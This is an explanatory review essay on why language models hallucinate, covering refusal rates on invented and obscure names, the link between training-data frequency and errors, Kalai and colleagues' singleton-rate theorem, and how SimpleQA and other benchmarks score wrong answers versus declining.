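There is some evidence that the strongest models of 2026 do better. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how well models recognise real researchers, founders and papers, and uses invented ones as a control. The leading models declined to recognise the invented ones almost every time, while smaller models with public weights more often produced fluent fabrications. However, the control measures how often a judge credits a model with verified facts, so its scores are not comparable to a false acceptance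 rate.

### False claims inside refusals

A response can be both a refusal and a fabrication, although so far each has counted as one or the other. Jung and Gonen read 64 refusals from different models and prompts, and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about some related thing. When they checked these claims on the web, they found something false or non-existent in 11 of the 23 responses, or 17% of all the refusals.

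In one of their examples, Qwen 3 8B was asked about the "Delta Air train crash". It correctly answered that no such event seems to be well documented, but then added that a train derailment near the Atlanta airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

With only 64 responses, the true share of refusals that contain a false claim could easily be from 10% to 28%. This share matters most for the models that look best because they decline most often. Llama-3.1-8B declines about 93% of PhantomBench questions. If 17% of those refusals contained a false claim, that would be about 16 per hundred questions, more than twice the 7 that it accepts outright. The model's own share might be lower, since the 64 responses came from several models. But a count of refusals overstates how often users get a response without false claims.

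### Are invented names a fair stand-in for obscure real ones?

Researchers can invent as many names as they need, and they always know that the right response to a question about one is to decline. Collecting and verifying obscure real facts takes a lot of work. Invented names would therefore be a convenient substitute if a model's behaviour on them predicted its behaviour on questions about obscure real facts.

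Jung and Gonen argue that it does. They compared the invented concepts with rare ones, which have at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common ones, which have at least 500. They measured how often eight models declined to answer questions about each kind, using four question types and two sets of concepts, for a total of 64 comparisons. Refusal rates on invented concepts correlate at 0.76 with those on rare concepts and at only 0.32 with those on common ones.

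The models also decline questions about invented and rare concepts in similar ways, for example by admitting uncertainty or asking for context. When they decline a question about a common concept, they more often treat the concept as real and object only to the question, perhaps because the concept has no particular date.

A correlation between refusal rates on invented and rare names shows that the models and prompts that produce many refusals on one also produce many on the other, but the rates can still differ. Suppose a model declines 90%, 60% and 30% of questions about invented names under three prompts, and 70%, 40% and 10% of questions about rare ones. The correlation is perfect, yet under each prompt the model attempts 20 more of every hundred questions about rare names. Some of the correlation must come from general caution, since the models that declined most often on invented concepts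 tended to decline more on common ones too.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that directly compares questions about invented items with questions about real but little-known ones. The paper mainly tests long conversations, but this experiment uses 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Art and research papers each have one group about invented items and one about real ones, with the same question templates for both. The real items are artworks from local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented work attributed to Aisha K. Belmonte.

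The models declined more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains no consistent trace of an invented item but a faint trace of an obscure one, enough to prompt a guess but too little to make it correct. If so, false acceptance rates understate how readily models fabricate answers to questions about real but obscure items.

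The effect of reasoning on refusal rates varied by developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often with reasoning than without it, especially on the obscure real items. The models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek declined less often with reasoning.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which studies the internal signals by which models distinguish known names from unknown ones, makes a point that fits the idea of a faint trace. A model can recognize that something exists without holding any of the facts a question asks for. This recognition can wrongly encourage the model to answer, and an invented name does not trigger it unless the name resembles something real.

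HalluLens finds a similar pattern with its two sets of invented names. Recombined species names consist of real scientific words, and GPT-4o accepts 66% of them but only 19% of the brainstormed names. The twelve other models also accept more of the recombined names. Familiar parts may well lead a model to treat an invented name somewhat like an obscure real one. The subject matter could also explain the gap, because so many real species have obscure Latin names that an unfamiliar one is no reason for suspicion.

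Another HalluLens result should be relevant here, but it is unusable as published because the main text and appendix contradict each other. Bang and colleagues sorted their invented businesses and events by how often the name of the city or country appears in books. The false acceptance rate for places of middling frequency is the lowest in the main text but the highest in the appendix. Their explanation, that models are least certain about places they only partly know, makes sense only if the appendix is right.

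HalluHard's comparison is small, covering two subjects with 50 questions in each group, and its invented items may simply look invented. People and language models tend to make up names in a recognisable style, so a model could detect that style without any sense of what it knows. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* raises this problem about its own invented names, which match the real ones in length but may not look as natural. It proposes a control that uses only real names, including those of things that became known after a model's training data end. These names look as natural as other real names, but the model can't have learned anything about what they refer to.

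## Why facts that appear once in training are guessed wrong

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, begins with a test of DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters. The prompt requested the day and month of first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, but only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

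Although the prompt included the option to decline, the model fabricated a date all three times. The dates differed, which suggests that the model was guessing. Models seldom make this mistake about Einstein's birthday, which appears in many documents.

### Accuracy and repetition

Two studies from 2022 established the link between repetition and accuracy. In one of them, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of a set of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and over 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents that the team sampled and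 read contained enough information to answer the question.

Two checks suggest that models do worse on questions about rare facts for reasons other than the questions being harder. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, and was already low on the rest. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a little of the fall, but the experiment is good evidence that repetition causes models to learn facts.

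The other study, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions with Wikipedia page views as the measure of popularity. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that scale mostly helps with popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues did find steady gains on rare facts, but so slow that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, several million times as many as BLOOM. (Their introduction gives a figure a thousand times lower.)

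Larger models have since closed much of this gap, at least for facts on Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish storing a fact from recalling it. They count a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They count it as known if the model can also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object.

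Google's Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it had to answer at once, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages and 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Reasoning before answering added 11.3 points for the popular pages and 20.1 for the obscure ones. The model's trouble with obscure facts was therefore mostly in retrieving them rather than storing them.

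That result may not extend to Kalai's birthday. Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent and other websites often repeat them, so even a fact from a little-read page is likely to appear more often in training than one from a single obituary or the minutes of a town meeting. The passage may also help a model infer a fact it never stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out guessable facts.

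Rarity also affects accuracy in longer answers. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for factual accuracy on popular subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones.

But a model's claims don't have to become less reliable as its subject gets more obscure. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested models on 600 subjects from Wikidata and measured each subject's popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about it. In the table, precision is the share of a model's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the known facts that the model produced.

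| | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4, precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |

DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 produced nearly the same share of the facts at every level of popularity, but on the least popular subjects, 63% of DeepSeek's claims were wrong, compared with 31% of GPT-5.4's. A difference in knowledge can hardly explain this, because DeepSeek recovered slightly more of the facts. GPT-5.4 probably left out more of the claims it was likely to get wrong.

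### Judging a statement and generating one

The frequency studies show that models lack rare facts, but they don't explain why a model that lacks a fact produces a false one instead of nothing. Kalai and colleagues offer a statistical explanation, which they refined in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Their explanation concerns base models and assumes that the training text contains no errors.

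The argument starts by comparing two tasks. In one, a program sees a statement and decides whether it is valid. Half the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. In the other task, the program generates statements itself. A language model can do both, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. To judge a statement, it can accept anything with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

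err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated statements that are wrong, err_judge is the error rate in judging, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text.

A model can misjudge in two ways, and both lead to false output. If it accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|. The same statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, which is where the factor of two comes from.

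If the model instead rejects true statements, it has given each of them a low probability. A calibrated model must still give the statements it rejects about the same total probability as they have in the training text. False statements far outnumber true ones, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

Ordinary pre-training keeps δ small. If δ were large, the model could fit its training text better just by scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

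A model can judge correctness better when the facts follow a pattern. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can often recognise a misspelling it has never seen, but birthdays follow none, so it can't infer one person's birthday from a million others. If a person is absent from the training data, the model can judge a proposed birthday for them no better than chance. Its judging error is then one half, and the inequality puts its generation error near 100%.

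### Estimating how many facts the model never saw

To turn this into an overall error rate, one needs the share of questions about facts missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of share from the fraction of observations that occur exactly once, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

If you remove one mention at random from a collection of birthday mentions, the chance that the rest don't include that person is the share of mentions whose person appears only once. The next mention from the same source is in almost the same position as the one removed, so this share estimates the chance that it will name someone new. On average, the estimate differs from the true chance by at most one divided by the number of mentions.

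This argument therefore uses the facts that appear once to estimate how much the model never saw. The supplement to the *Nature* article points out that a learner could memorise every fact it has seen, even once, and answer all of those correctly. The theorem only guarantees errors about facts the model never saw. Kandpal and colleagues found that real models also often get wrong the facts that appear in only a few training documents, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

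### The theorem and an example

The theorem for arbitrary facts assumes that each question has a fixed set of possible answers and that chance picks the correct one, independently of every other question. Each fact has a single wording. Each training example pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know", which also counts as valid. Test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, any learning method produces a model with

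err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, which is 364 for birthdays. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N.

Suppose the training data include the birthdays of 10,000 people, 2,000 of them once and the other 8,000 six times each. That makes 50,000 mentions, so sr, the share of mentions that are the only one for that person, is 2,000/50,000, or 4%. About 4% of further mentions from the same source should then be about people outside the 10,000, and a calibrated base model would get nearly all of their birthdays wrong.

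The singleton rate, sr, is the share of birthday mentions in the training data that are about people who appear only once. If 2,000 of 10,000 people appear once, they are 20% of the people, but sr is at most about 11%, which it reaches when the other 8,000 appear twice each. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Under their own definition, this holds only if 20% of the mentions are singletons.

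The guaranteed minimum is also much lower than the 4% estimate. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the correction terms in this example are 0.5% and 45%, which make the minimum negative and therefore uninformative. At the same singleton rate, the minimum rises above zero only beyond about 15 million mentions and reaches 2.9% at a billion. The correction terms are safety margins that make the theorem hold in unfavourable cases. For the smaller data set, 4% is still a sensible estimate, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

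Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple learner that nearly attains the bound. It memorises every answer in its training data. For a question that the data never answers, it declines as often as the source of the data declines that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its refusal rate on these questions therefore depends on how often writers say they don't know, even though the learner itself knows none of the answers. People who write about someone's birthday usually know the date, so a base model that imitates them will seldom decline to give one. Post-training has to teach the model to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

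### What a refusal gains and costs

Refusals are most useful on obscure questions, where the model's guesses are usually wrong. If a model gets 90% of a set of questions right, declining 100 of them avoids 10 errors but loses 90 correct answers. At 10% accuracy, declining 100 avoids 90 errors and loses only 10 correct answers. For birthdays the model never saw in training, a random guess is right one time in 365, so declining loses almost no correct answers.

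A model could benefit from declining obscure questions even if it couldn't tell which of its answers were right. GPT-3 answered 19% of the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions correctly. If it had declined them all, it would have avoided 3,240 errors and lost 760 correct answers.

Declining every question about obscure subjects would work much less well for newer models. By Calderon and colleagues' figures, Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 60% of the facts from little-viewed Wikipedia pages without reasoning (it had encoded 94.5% of them and recalled 63.3% of those), and more with reasoning. Declining every question about those pages would probably prevent more correct answers than errors. Such a model has to identify the individual questions it can't answer, which is harder than recognizing that a subject is obscure.

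### Errors that the argument leaves out

The bound is a minimum, so a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee few fabrications. Documents constantly repeat the capitals of countries, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Publications should have a low rate too, because authors list their papers on websites and CVs, and other papers cite them. Yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues plausibly suggest that the network may store such facts less reliably than a plain database of titles would.

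Real facts are also less arbitrary than the theorem assumes. On PopQA, accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high and hardly depended on the subject's popularity, probably because a name often hints at a country. A model can guess such a fact correctly without having seen it, and would then lose a correct answer by declining.

Most errors that the best models make about facts in Wikipedia involve facts they have encoded, not facts they never saw. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, encoded facts accounted for more than 70% of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the share was larger for stronger models.

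Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found a related failure when they gave models a short biography that fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases. In many of these cases, the model failed to use relevant facts that it got right when asked about them separately.

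The statistical argument is strongest for base models and for rare facts, such as a private person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely confirm the relation between facts that appear once in training, calibration and hallucination. For frontier models on better-documented subjects, failed recall seems to matter more.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the assistants people use must make errors. A model that always declines makes none, which is consistent with the inequality because the model's δ is large. If the training text declines 5% of questions and the model declines all of them, δ is 0.95 and the bound is far below zero. Post-training can move a model in this direction, since the model no longer has to match the training text. Kalai and colleagues blame the guessing that survives post-training mainly on tests that give no credit for declining to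 answer.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much broader claim that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They define hallucination as any difference between a model's output and that of a ground truth, a computable function that assigns exactly one correct output to every input.

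The proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. If we number all the models in some class, such as those that run in polynomial time, and number all possible inputs, we can construct a ground truth whose correct output for input 1 differs from model 1's output, whose correct output for input 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one input, and a small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and draws the same conclusion.

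The proof is sound, but its ground truth is constructed to contradict the models. It shows that no model is right in every conceivable world, which has little bearing on how models answer questions about birthdays in the real world. The definition also counts "I don't know" as an error unless that is the single correct output.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They say a model without hallucinations is easy to build. It could look up answers in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, use a calculator for arithmetic, and output "I don't know" for everything else.

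Xu and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. They limit their claim to useful models, which must eventually answer something outside their training data, and say that such a model will hallucinate in some formal world. They also exempt systems with an external database from their main theorem. Their position is therefore compatible with Kalai's, and much of the dispute is about whether a refusal counts as a failure.

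*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) explicitly counts silence or a refusal as failure to complete the task. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate, so any sentence the model produces contradicts the request. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable when measuring ability, but a user who asks for a birthday and gets "I don't know" has received no false information.

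Another reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which a single ground truth makes every language model hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. It argues that the probability of hallucinating can still be made negligible. Both can be true because infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability if users almost never enter them.

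Refusals can eliminate false answers in principle, but the database-and-calculator model can look up whether it holds an answer before responding, while a neural network has no list to check. Calderon and colleagues found that a network may supply a fact in one context and fail to produce it in another.

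## How accuracy scoring rewards guessing: OpenAI's experiments on SimpleQA

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers don't teach this well enough because they judge models by tests that give no credit for declining. Their numerical evidence comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI published in 2024.

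### What SimpleQA counts as an error

Wei and colleagues wanted questions with a single answer that would never change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered with either Chicago or the name of a law firm, so the annotators who wrote the questions had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where". A second annotator answered each question independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people.

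As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions. After reading every disagreement, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Some were ambiguous, and for others reputable websites contradicted each other, for instance about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Haas and colleagues later reduced the set to 1,000 questions to remove wrong labels, near-duplicates and overrepresented topics. The differences in error rate discussed below are much larger than 3%, so faults on this scale hardly affect the comparisons.

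A ChatGPT model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A vague or incomplete answer counts as not attempted if nothing in it is false. For example, if the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, a response that names Malia and admits uncertainty about the other child is not attempted. A response that admits to not knowing the names but says he has three children is incorrect. If the right answer is 120,000, "more than 50,000" is not attempted and "113,000" is incorrect. So a model can avoid errors on SimpleQA by being vague as well as by declining.

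### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

On the web page for their preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The last row of the table follows from the other three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Error rate when answering | 54% | 76% |

On SimpleQA, o4-mini has the higher accuracy because it answered 2 more of every hundred questions correctly, but it also answered 49 more incorrectly. Only about 4% of those 51 additional answers were right. Because the published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 6%, still far below the 30% for the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models on HalluLens.

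If the two OpenAI models know the same things, gpt-5-thinking-mini avoided 49 of o4-mini's 75 errors and lost only 2 of its 24 correct answers. If it had declined the same number of questions at random, it would have lost about 12 correct answers. Treating the decision to answer as a crude two-level confidence score gives an AUROC of roughly 0.8, which is good but within the usual range for factual questions. The two models could therefore produce the results in the table without differing greatly in knowledge.

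This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though. Kalai and colleagues don't say whether the models share a base model. If gpt-5-thinking-mini has learned more facts than o4-mini, it could have answered more than 24 questions correctly by attempting them all, so its refusals reduced its accuracy more than they seem to have.

Wei and colleagues (2024) reported results for a similar pair of models. OpenAI's o1-mini declined 28.5% of the questions and GPT-4o mini declined 0.9%. GPT-4o mini got 0.5 percentage points more right and 27.1 points more wrong, so about 2% of its additional answers were correct. The share was larger when comparing two larger models from different companies. GPT-4o answered 34 more questions per hundred than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a net increase of 9.3 correct answers and 24.7 wrong ones, so 27% of the additional answers were correct. Some of GPT-4o's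 extra correct answers may reflect broader knowledge.

Error rates depend on a model's knowledge as well as its tendency to guess. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the SimpleQA results of two open-weight models with those of o4-mini, all without web access. The smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, got 6.7% right and 91.4% wrong, while o4-mini got 23.4% right and 75.0% wrong. Both gave a wrong answer to about 98% of the questions they didn't get right, so their tendency to guess was about the same. The 16-point difference in their error rates comes from o4-mini's greater knowledge, which is also how OpenAI explains it.

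On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, o4-mini got 35.6% right and 36.1% wrong. That leaves about 28% without a graded answer, compared with under 2% on SimpleQA, so a model's willingness to answer can vary between question sets. Some of the missing answers could be safety refusals to protect someone's privacy, but the published rates don't separate these from cases where the model declined because it was unsure.

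OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that the reasoning model o3 made more claims than its predecessor, o1, which increased the number of both accurate and hallucinated claims. The effect was small on SimpleQA and larger on PersonQA. OpenAI didn't know the cause and called for more research.

### From scoring to guessing, step by step

Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with how answers are scored. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn zero, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than refusing whenever p is above zero.

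On 1,000 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses at random would score about 2.7 points on average and give about 997 false dates, while a model that always declines would score zero.

Suppose one model declines to answer whenever it lacks the information, and never hallucinates. A second model is identical except that it guesses in those cases. The second will have higher expected accuracy because each guess has some chance of being right, but most people would prefer to use the first.

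The next premise is that the tests developers care about mostly use this kind of scoring. Kalai and colleagues support it with a survey of benchmarks. Their argument also requires that developers choose among model versions and training methods partly by these scores. As evidence, they point out that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and several OpenAI publications give results on many of the same benchmarks. These publications show that companies advertise the scores. It is reasonable to think the scores also influence which models and training methods companies choose, but the publications don't establish it.

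Kalai and colleagues conclude from these premises that post-training preserves guessing that it could otherwise remove. This can happen without anyone wanting a model to fabricate. A team that keeps a version with 24% accuracy over one with 22% may also keep 49 more false answers per hundred questions without having measured them. Right-or-wrong scores would encourage guessing more directly if the team also used them as rewards in reinforcement learning.

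The argument explains why models might fail to decline, but not why they lack the answers. Kalai and colleagues rely on a separate result, about facts that appear once in training, to explain that. They concede on their web page that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. In their account, accuracy scoring removes a reason to correct a tendency that models acquire in pre-training.

### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

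Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten evaluations from influential leaderboards. Two of these, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, are collections of tests. The other evaluations came from SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions.

Nine of the ten benchmarks give essentially no credit for answering "I don't know." Some are multiple-choice tests with no option to decline. Others check a mathematical answer or run tests on submitted code.

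The exception is WildBench, which has a language model grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A refusal could therefore get some credit but still score below a fabrication. Using language models as graders also encourages bluffing, because they sometimes mark wrong answers as correct.

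Humanity's Last Exam ranked models by accuracy, but it also reported calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from how often it is right. When Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025, most models had calibration errors above 70% and accuracy below 30%, so the benchmark did show how overconfident they were.

The survey supports the premise about scoring, but few of its ten tests ask for obscure facts. Most test mathematics, scientific reasoning, programming or following instructions. Picking the likeliest of four options when unsure makes sense on a multiple-choice test, but a model selected for this may not also invent a stranger's birthday in conversation. The survey includes no evidence on whether the habit transfers. SimpleQA, the benchmark most relevant to the problem, has always counted refusals separately.

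### A penalty that makes some guesses unprofitable

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question's instructions. For a chosen confidence threshold t between 0 and 1, a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

An answer with probability p of being right then has the expected score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

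This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the best policy is to answer when p is above the threshold and decline when it is below. The next table gives the penalty at three thresholds and the expected score of an answer with a 60%, 80% or 95% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% chance | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
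| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. At a threshold of 0, the penalty is zero, so the rule is the same as ordinary accuracy scoring.

A scoring rule can discourage guessing without negative marks. Giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer leads to the same decisions as the version with negative marks, because it only rescales the scores and shifts them upwards. At a threshold of 0.75, a refusal would be worth three quarters of a correct answer. School exam designers know both versions. Several Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

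The formula also gives the penalty at which a model's extra answers stop being worthwhile. On HalluLens, Llama-3.3-70B gave 9.8 more right answers and 22.3 more wrong answers per hundred questions than Llama-3.1-70B, so that penalty is 9.8/22.3, or about 0.44. This corresponds to a threshold of about 0.30, the share of the extra answers that were right. Even the smallest penalty in the table, one point, would put Llama-3.3-70B behind by more than 12 points per hundred questions.

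o4-mini comes out ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini only if a false answer does less than 2/49 (about 0.04) times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

These break-even points apply to the extra answers as a batch. If the newer Llama model can identify which of them are very likely to be right, it should still give those answers at any of the three thresholds and decline the rest.

Penalising errors can also push scores below zero on a test as hard as SimpleQA. With one point off for each error, o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4. All eight models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 would score below zero too, because none of them got even half of its attempted answers right. A program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would score zero and rank above all of these models. That ranking is correct if a false answer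 does as much harm as a true one does good, but it doesn't show which model knows most. A sensible report would therefore give accuracy beside the penalised score.

Wei and colleagues had themselves suggested a fixed penalty, after describing a flaw in the score they used to rank models. That score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted, it equals

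F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

The SimpleQA paper shows that a model can always raise its expected F-score by guessing when it is at least 50% sure, but guessing can also help at lower confidence. The F-score is twice the number of correct answers, divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted. If a model with score F attempts one more question and has probability p of getting it right, the denominator rises by 1 and the numerator rises by 2p on average. The guess therefore raises the expected score whenever p is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 40% gains, on average, from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right.

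The F-score is still much better than accuracy. It ranks gpt-5-thinking-mini above o4-mini, at about 30% to 24%. But Haas and colleagues report an F-score of 55.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best result on their cleaned-up question set at the time of publication. At that level, a guess improves the score on average if its chance of being right exceeds about 28%. Most users would probably want the model to be surer than that before it gave them a name or a date.

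### Telling the model how it will lose points

Wei and colleagues suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the scoring rule, an arrangement they call an open rubric. If the penalty is secret, a model can't determine whether 60% confidence is enough to answer. A model that often declines will score poorly under a lenient rule, and one that guesses freely will score poorly under a strict rule, so only a perfect model can be best under both. If the prompt states the confidence threshold, a single model can adapt its answers to each rule.

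"Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls the desired result behavioural calibration. A model is behaviourally calibrated if, at every stated threshold, it answers the questions on which its chance of being right is above the threshold and declines the others. An evaluator can test this without asking the model for a confidence percentage, by running the same questions with different thresholds and counting the correct, wrong and declined responses each time.

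The *Nature* version of their paper, published in 2026, applies this idea to SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues gave four frontier models all 4,326 questions under several instructions about when to abstain. According to the notes that accompany their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, they graded the answers using the original SimpleQA instructions. The notes also describe a bootstrap test, which resamples the data many times to estimate whether a difference between conditions could be due to chance.

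This design avoids the main weakness of comparing o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, because it tests the same network under every instruction, so each model's stored knowledge stays constant. If a model's refusal rate changes with the wording of the rule, the wording must be the cause. The error rate on the questions it answers then shows whether it withheld its doubtful answers or just declined more often.

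A stated threshold also sets a standard that doesn't depend on other models. If a model answers only when it is at least 75% confident, at least 75% of its answers should be right. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted, so it would have had to decline many more to meet that standard.

Such an experiment can't test the claim that leaderboards influence how developers choose and train models, because it changes only the instructions given to finished models. A model might ignore a stated penalty because nobody trained it to respond to one. It might also respond well, which would mean that it kept the ability to decline after post-training but that ordinary prompts don't elicit it.

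### Would people use an assistant that declines more often?

The best-known objection to the proposal is commercial. In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, published by Live Science, Wei Xing, an assistant professor, accepts that the assistant would hallucinate less if it answered only when it was more than 75% confident, but he expects this to ruin the user experience. He thinks users want confident answers to any question, and that a company competing for them has little reason to offer an assistant that declines to answer.

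Kalai and colleagues' proposal partly addresses this, because each application can set its own confidence threshold. A quiz app could tell the model to make its best guess, while a pharmacy could require 90% confidence. Refusal rates on SimpleQA are also higher than users would see in practice, since OpenAI deliberately chose hard questions for it and people mostly ask about better-known things. OpenAI did release gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declines half of the SimpleQA questions.

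But the reply does not refute Xing's main point. If customers prefer an assistant with a low threshold for answering, companies can set a low threshold no matter how benchmarks score refusals. Open rubrics would then help customers who want a cautious model find one, but would not change how the most popular assistants behave. How many people would leave an assistant that declined more often is an empirical question, and probably depends on whether they notice the fabrications they get now.

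Xing also argues that estimating confidence takes more computation than simply answering, and that cheaper chips won't remove the difference. Kalai and colleagues argue that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. A small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to work out which questions it can handle. The two claims are compatible because Kalai and colleagues compare knowing one's limits with knowing the answers, while Xing compares answering with a confidence check to answering without one. The amount of extra computation depends on the method. Asking a question 100 times to see how often the answers agree, as Wei and colleagues did, takes too much computation for a chatbot, but asking for a percentage alongside the answer adds only a few words.

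### Other reasons a model might guess

The pressure to answer may come more from training on human preferences, a common way to train assistants, than from leaderboards. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible fabrication can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. If so, a company that trains on these preferences would teach its models to guess even if it ignored leaderboards.

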